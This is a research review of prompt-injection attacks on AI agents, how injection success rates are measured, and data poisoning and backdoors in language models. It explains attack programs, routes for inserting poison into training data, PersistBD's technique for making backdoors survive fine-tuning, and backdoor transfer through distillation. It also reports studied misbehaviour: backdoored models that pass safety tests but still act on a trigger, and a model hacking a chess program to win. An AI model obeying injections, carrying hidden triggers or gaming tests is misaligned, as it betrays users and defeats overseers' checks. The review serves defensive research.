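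Researchers ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of injections, then tested both copies on 40 other tasks against three attacks they had not been trained on. Two of these attacks were adaptive and had about 250 attempts at each task. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 19 of the 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

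"Easier to hijack" here means easier than the copy trained on the smaller collection. The team chose these 40 tasks because the untrained Qwen model had fallen to simple attacks on them, so both rounds of training probably helped. The researchers repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but every gap after the first was only one or two tasks. The two collections also came from different programs, so the experiment does not show that adding injections to a collection makes it worse.

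The evidence does support the view that the number of injections is a poor guide to their value. He and colleagues suspect that both programs found a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished, and kept rewording them. Both programs have rules meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

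PIPETTE rewards new tricks instead. A language model describes how each successful injection works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. When a new injection succeeds, another model scores from 0 to 1 how well the strategies on the list explain it. The attack program then earns a bonus of

1 − score,

so a reworded old trick earns almost nothing. An injection that fails gets no bonus, however original it is.

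Adaptive attacks still succeeded in up to 4 of the 40 tasks against agents trained on PIPETTE's collection with a method that also gave feedback on individual tokens. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before training. These are good results, but the model that wrote the adaptive injections had only about 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might succeed in more tasks.

### What the published rates count

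Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, shows how much a success rate depends on the test.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario paused an agent partway through a job, such as sorting an inbox, and let the participant write one passage that the agent would read next. To succeed, the passage had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to give the user no hint of it. Participants could see the conversation so far, watch how the agent responded and try again.

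The success rate per attempt, meaning one try at one scenario with one model, ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers rarely know so much about the agent's task. But the rates also count beginners' first attempts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than the average. Several of the companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped the organisers, and their staff are among the paper's authors.

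Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of "very strong" attacks, the attack success rate rose steeply with the number of attempts.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Result |
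|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Share of scenarios that anyone broke at least once, in about 12,000 attempts altogether | 35% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Share of attacks that succeeded, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |

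The rates for 2026 models also need careful reading. One version of the Gray Swan benchmark replays attacks from its competitions and estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. These stored attacks do not adapt to the model under test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, which reports a 2.0% chance for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the chance fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. For Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, the chance over 15 attempts was 16.5%.

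OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, also for 15 attempts, while Anthropic's card reports 20.0% for Sol. The two companies must have used different attacks or settings, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%.

Testing with stored attacks can also make a strong model look more resistant than it is. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. Most of these attacks had originally succeeded against weaker models, and such attacks rarely work on stronger ones. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

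OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender learn by competing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded against Sol. The Astra card reports 99.79% resistance for the newer model, or an attack success rate of 0.21%.

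That is an 18-fold improvement, compared with about threefold on the Gray Swan benchmark. The two tests count different things, but we would expect a gap this large if training against GPT-Red helps most with attacks that resemble GPT-Red's. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests from its system cards because recent models almost always pass them.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, no attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

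The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. AgentShield's *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* cites a 31.5% success rate for an adaptive attacker against Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, before any safeguards. AgentShield sells security products, and the two figures may not cover the same safeguards, so the fall from 31.5% to zero may overstate how much the new model contributed.

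Zero successes in 129 scenarios also do not establish that the true success rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the tasks that matter, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about one time in 20. They are not a random sample, because Anthropic chose them, and an attacker can choose others.

### Why a low rate can still matter

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

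1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Sending a hundred emails costs almost nothing, so a defence that stops 99% of injections may give little protection against a patient attacker.

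Real attempts are not independent. Two agents could both give an attacker an average success rate of 1% but respond very differently to repeated attacks. If each attempt against the first agent has an independent 1% chance of success on any task, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If attacks on the second agent always succeed on one task in 100 and never on the others, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task have only a 1% chance of succeeding, because repeating an attack that can't work doesn't help.

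The results for Opus 4.5 lie between these extremes. The success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, from which the formula predicts 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Evidently, some scenarios took only a few attempts to break, while nearly all the benchmark's attacks failed in others.

An adaptive attacker can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because learning from each failure improves the odds of later attempts. Correlation can also help an attacker with many targets. If thousands of people use the same agent, an injection that works reliably against one person's agent is likely to work against most of the others.

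The formula also requires a rate for single attempts, but many published rates already include retries. Astra's 8.5% covers 15 attempts. Treating it as the rate for one attempt would give a 74% chance of success in 15, almost nine times the measured figure. Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5, by contrast, is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the share of environments in which at least one succeeded could be considerably higher.

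### Capability or training?

Newer models clearly do better in these tests. It is less clear that greater capability is the reason, since each new model also gets new training against injections.

Dziemian and colleagues compared the competition's success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85%, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a developer trained its model seemed to matter more than how capable the model was.

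Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training. Among Anthropic's models in the competition, attacks succeeded least often against the most capable, Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and the smallest, Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Haiku (12.0%) than against Sonnet (13.8%).

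OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also rank differently depending on the test. Sol, the most capable of the three, was the hardest to hijack on the Gray Swan benchmark but the easiest against GPT-Red, with a hijack rate of 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

A new model generation does not always improve resistance to prompt injection. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol scored 20.0%, practically the same as the older GPT-5.5 at 20.8%. The large improvement came with Astra, for which OpenAI says it scaled up adversarial training against GPT-Red. Astra is also much more capable, so the improvement could come from training, capability or both, but the results fit training better than capability alone.

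Safeguards around the model can matter as much as the model itself. In Anthropic's browser test, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 reduced the attack success rate from 13.8% to 8.0%. Keeping Sonnet and adding improved safeguards reduced it to 1.9%.

More capable models also help attackers. OpenAI built the model it uses to attack Atlas from its own frontier models, and expects it to improve as they do. Outside attackers can also use capable models, although they can't see the agent's reasoning as OpenAI can. A benchmark of attacks from early 2026 cannot show how well a model will resist injections written with the help of later models.

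### Injections on the open web

Laboratory rates also do not measure how often agents encounter injections in ordinary use. Google looked for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers searched for known injection patterns, then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. These were very common because research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them.

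Much of what remained was harmless or merely self-serving. Some website owners told AI agents to write like a bird, and others tried to keep agents away or to make their own pages rank higher in AI search results. The malicious injections were meant to make agents reveal data such as access keys, or delete the files on a user's machine. The number of these malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

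The prompt injections in Google's study of the web were mostly crude. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google's researchers say they mainly found individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. They did not find the advanced techniques that recent research papers describe, and they thought an injection meant to delete files was unlikely to work.

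Forcepoint, a security company, published the results of its own search in the same week and reported more serious attempts at fraud. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign that some attackers share tools.

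The 32% increase covers three months and does not measure how many agents read the pages or obeyed them. Both searches also relied on recognisable phrases, so they would tend to find crude injections and miss those worded like an ordinary office note. Google left social media out of its scan, and Common Crawl does not contain private email, so neither study would include a careful injection sent to one company's inbox.

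## How much poisoned data does it take, and does scale protect a model?

A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and in tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, the number needed did not grow with model size. A more harmful backdoor took far more poisoned text. Size alone does not seem to protect a model, though results vary with the kind of poison. Further ordinary training weakens many backdoors but does not reliably remove them.

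### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Their four attacks aimed to make a model output gibberish, hold false beliefs, break its safety rules or reveal its prompt. Three still had a measurable effect after the models were fine-tuned into chatbots. The gibberish attack persisted even with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

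If an attacker needs a fixed share, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more data. A common rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. Suppose each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens. To reach 0.1%, an attacker would need about 7,100 documents for the smaller model. For the larger one, the number would be

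0.001 × 260,000,000,000 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows like this. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, following the 20-token rule, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. For each of these eight set-ups, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which made 72 models.

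Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

They measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a model assigns the n tokens of a text the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p<sub>i</sub>).

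The researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680), which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

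The drop from 155,000 documents to 250 overstates the change for this attack. Zhang and colleagues had already made the gibberish attack work with 0.001% poisoned data, so under the older assumption the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 1,550 documents. The more important finding is that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same while the clean data grew more than twentyfold.

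One likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution.

They found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. A model processes examples in batches and adjusts its parameters after each batch. Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments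 to learn the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, behaved the same way.

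These experiments have limits. Gibberish is easy to measure but does little harm, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones. The language-switching backdoor weakened slowly when the researchers continued training on only clean data. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

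### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous behaviour. Their backdoor makes a command-line agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one fixed command is enough for many different attacks.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model as an agent in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

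The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything once the agent is in use.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first imitated a chat in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The second was ordinary prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that described the command as the normal step whenever the trigger appeared. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the imitation chats succeeded on 3.2% of test prompts and the prose on 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the chats teach a habit of replying, which later training on clean chats overwrites, whereas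 the model learns the content of the prose as fact. The prose is also harder to spot when filtering the data.

The table gives the results for the prose documents after all three stages, averaged over three runs. A prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
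| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time when the trigger was the file path and 1.8% of the time when it was the rare string. It almost never issued the command without a trigger, and it performed as well as a clean model on ordinary tests.

Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents for these results. When they used 250, the attack never succeeded in five runs covering all three model sizes. Their documents were only roughly 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poisoned text in the gibberish experiment. But even with 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more poisoned text than that experiment used, the attack succeeded on no more than 1.4% of prompts.

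These runs also do not show that the same number of poisoned documents is enough at every model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. With the full dose and the file path, the attack's success rate on the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84%. The researchers also did not test intermediate doses of the file-path trigger on the largest model, so the number needed could be anywhere between 250 and 500,000 documents.

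The figure of 250 is therefore evidence that simple backdoors need very little data, but it is not a threshold for backdoors in general.

### Are larger models safer?

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amounts of poisoned and clean data, and the larger models were more vulnerable. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites an earlier study of a still larger model, which had 72 billion parameters and also learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

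Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found by contrast that the largest model kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning than the smallest. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised preference for the favoured company by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest model (65 million parameters) and the largest (1.3 billion). After fine-tuning on clean conversations, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

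The two results may differ because this poison had no trigger. A preference for Boeing can affect any conversation about aircraft, so ordinary fine-tuning has more chances to change it than to change a response to a trigger string that never appears in clean data. The models were also very small, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

When fine-tuning data is poisoned, the design of the poison may matter more than the size of the model. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 open models with 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. In 11 of them, the most effective design succeeded more than 70% of the time. Features such as output length predicted success better than the number of parameters did.

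None of this supports relying on size as a defence. A larger training set also has to come from more sources, which gives an attacker more chances to add poisoned data.

### How poisoned text could get into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an outsider to get poisoned material into a training set.

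The first attack works on datasets that are published as lists of web addresses, as many image collections are. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the list was made. Some of the domains have expired by then, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, would have cost $60 a year. They bought several expired domains themselves and, without serving any images, recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

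The second exploits Wikipedia's regular snapshots, which many developers use as training data. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, and the researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. They made no edits themselves but estimated, without accounting for editing limits and bans, that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles this way.

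At the time, they found no sign that anyone had bought domains to poison a dataset. Six of the datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that let a downloader discard any image that has changed. This blocks the domain attack, but it also discards images that changed for harmless reasons. In one collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals.

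Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern training set. Common Crawl is the public web archive that Google searched for injections. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the training data for the open Olmo 3 models, and all of FineWeb, another widely used collection. Graf and colleagues asked whether an attacker could get text into such collections by posting comments on other people's pages.

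They estimated the chance in three steps. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. When they replaced real comments in stored copies of these pages with planted ones, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text. Of those, 5.5% also passed the filters for format, language and quality that the makers of Dolma 3 use. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

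0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 attempts, if the filters treated those pages as they did the ones in the sample.

A program that posts comments automatically could easily post 6,300 of them, but that might not be enough to plant a backdoor. The test comments averaged about 38 words, much shorter than the 1,680-token documents in the gibberish experiment. Graf and colleagues also didn't post anything on live websites, where spam protection could block many attempts.

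Text planted in automated advertisements never reached the training data, because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

These estimates apply to open datasets, whose makers publish their filters. Graf and colleagues caution that the large AI companies may crawl and filter the web differently, so the chance of getting a comment into their training data could be higher or lower.

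Fine-tuning data is harder for outsiders to reach, but Souly and colleagues note that developers often get it from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. An attacker could also publish a model with a backdoor and wait for other developers to build on it.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

A developer who starts from poisoned data or a poisoned model will usually train the model further, which might remove the backdoor by accident or by design. The best-known evidence against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then safety-trained them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely,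 so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

One of these backdoors made a model write code with security holes. The larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. But Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors after pretraining, so their experiments could not show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long.

The command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues does come from pretraining, and it survived later training. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, it worked on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, so a test straight after pretraining would have badly underestimated the danger. The fine-tuning data was clean, but it taught the model the format agents use to issue commands, which let it act on what it had already learned. The two later stages left the rate almost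 unchanged.

Ordinary fine-tuning weakened backdoors much more in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In this study, an attacker releases a model with a backdoor, and another developer then trains it as a coding agent. When a certain comment appears in the code, the agent uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The attack worked in all 100 test cases at first. After fine-tuning on successful coding tasks, it worked in 7 to 20, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning on further tasks then changed these numbers very little.

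The researchers also worked out how an attacker could make a backdoor last. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger. One small step of ordinary training changes it to approximately

L − η(g<sub>b</sub>·g<sub>c</sub>),

where η is the size of the step, and g<sub>b</sub> and g<sub>c</sub> are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the loss on clean tasks. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and training on clean tasks weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, it has almost no effect.

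Their method, PersistBD, trains the model further before release to lower L and make the gradients agree more closely. The attacker needs to know what kind of task the developer will train on, but not the developer's data. The table shows the number of test cases, out of 100, in which the backdoor still worked.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
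|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

A developer might well have rejected the largest of these models. The original 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding test, but only 6.7% once it had the backdoor and 5.3% after PersistBD. The attack on the 7B model is more convincing, because the original solved none of the tasks and so its score could not drop.

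Training aimed at removing backdoors works better than ordinary training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a method for a defender who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger. The defender first installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

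In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's behaviour instead of the original behaviour. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Performance on ordinary tasks fell modestly, by about 4 percentage points with one version of the method.

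Attackers can make removal harder by installing several backdoors in the same model. When a model had two to four, the first step erased only about 36% of them, although the second step cleared 19 of the 21 that the researchers checked. Huang and colleagues installed all these backdoors by fine-tuning and did not optimise them to survive further training. The method has not yet been tested against PersistBD or against a backdoor learned in pretraining.

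## Can poison be found in the data or in the finished model?

Inspection catches some poison, but a dataset or model that passes may still be compromised. Training data can pass on a trait that has no visible connection to its content, and some poisoned examples do almost nothing until a developer mixes them with clean ones. One scanner for finished models found most of the simple backdoors its makers tested it on, but in theory a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no feasible test would find. An attacker who can only poison the data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor, but to detect it, defenders need examples of the trigger, which are hard to get.

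### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that bears no visible relation to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. A reviewer who reads the teacher's outputs and finds nothing wrong therefore cannot be sure that the student is safe.

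Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the basic experiment with two small open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They gave a model a system prompt that made it love a particular animal, such as owls. This was the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of whole numbers.
3. They threw away every answer that was not simply a list of numbers below 1,000, and kept 30,000 of the rest.
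4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these lists. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The students came to prefer their teachers' animals. Llama students trained this way chose the target animal almost every time.

The system prompt slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. This link could be meaningful, since a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the original model's parameters before making both teacher and student from it. The noise should drown out meaningful links, but the students' preferences shifted more than without it, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They conclude that the signal depends mostly on accidental connections between parameters.

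This would explain why the student normally has to start from the same parameters as the teacher. A copy of the model has the same accidental connections, so training it to produce the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's preference. In a different model, the same numbers aren't connected to that preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern when they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student made from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy at counting letters. A student made from Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as before, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

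A filter that looks for meaning finds nothing in such data, because a list of numbers contains no mentions of owls to delete. Cloud and colleagues failed to identify the trait even when they had another language model examine the data. However, shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal, and in later work paraphrasing did too.

Hadley and Gultepe also found a possible way to audit the data. They averaged the gradients that the lists would produce in the original model. For teachers whose preference they had created by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, the average gradient pointed partly in the vector's direction. An auditor would need the right original model to do this, and Hadley and Gultepe report this result only for these teachers.

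### Backdoors that pass from teacher to student

A backdoor is harder to transfer than a preference for owls, because the student has to learn both the behaviour and its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model with 9 billion parameters to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, which it did for 95.5% of such prompts. They then had it continue lists of numbers and kept about 90,000 answers that were most characteristic of it. These answers contained no names or French. Students trained on these answers responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never to prompts with a male name or no name. The backdoor also worked for female names that the teacher had not seen in training.

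For this result, the students learned from the teacher's token probabilities as well as its answers. Where the teacher wrote a 7, for example, the data also recorded the probability it gave to a 3 or a 9. These probabilities reveal much more about the teacher than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, they needed 4.5 million lists, from a somewhat different teacher. The share of prompts with a female name that the student answered in French peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

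An attacker who can only publish text would therefore find this a slow and unreliable way to spread a backdoor. A developer who distils from someone else's model with access to its probabilities runs a greater risk. Even then, the effect ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three student models, and the researchers strengthened it by training only part of each model, which they say is not standard practice.

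In another test, Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking the program. Students trained on 100,000 of its number lists, again using the teacher's probabilities, tried to hack 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Some developers now use on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next token. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave several teachers a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests if the prompt contained a particular rare word. They then trained students on a set of prompts, only a small share of which contained that word.

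When 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, the attack succeeded against the students on 31.7% to 71.7% of triggered test prompts, depending on the pair of models. With 2%, the success rate reached 89.2% for a student with 3 billion parameters. Three older methods, which train the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, had success rates of 53.3% to 61.7% under the same conditions. The student from on-policy distillation also complied with 15.8% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so ordinary safety tests might have detected a problem.

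Someone inspecting the training prompts would see nothing more suspicious than a few unusual words. Checking the student's answers during training would not be enough either, because the backdoor still spread when Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer the student wrote. When they averaged the teacher's probabilities for matching prompts with and without the trigger, the student behaved almost the same with the trigger as without it, so the backdoor had passed through the difference in those probabilities. The student didn't need to be a copy of the teacher, because the trigger was in the student's prompts. A teacher with 32 billion parameters passed its backdoor to a student with 8 billion.

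Fu and colleagues built a defence on this finding. Their software replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. If the probabilities differ too much, the student learns from the reworded version. This reduced the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. The defence assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word, so it may miss triggers such as a date or a style of writing.

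### Homeopathic learning

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until clean ones were added. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Developers usually expect clean data to weaken poison or, as in the experiments with 250 documents, to make little difference.

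In their main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

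Longer training does not explain the difference. A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the full mixture took, still produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate was at most 4.0%.

They found the same pattern in three experiments without number lists:

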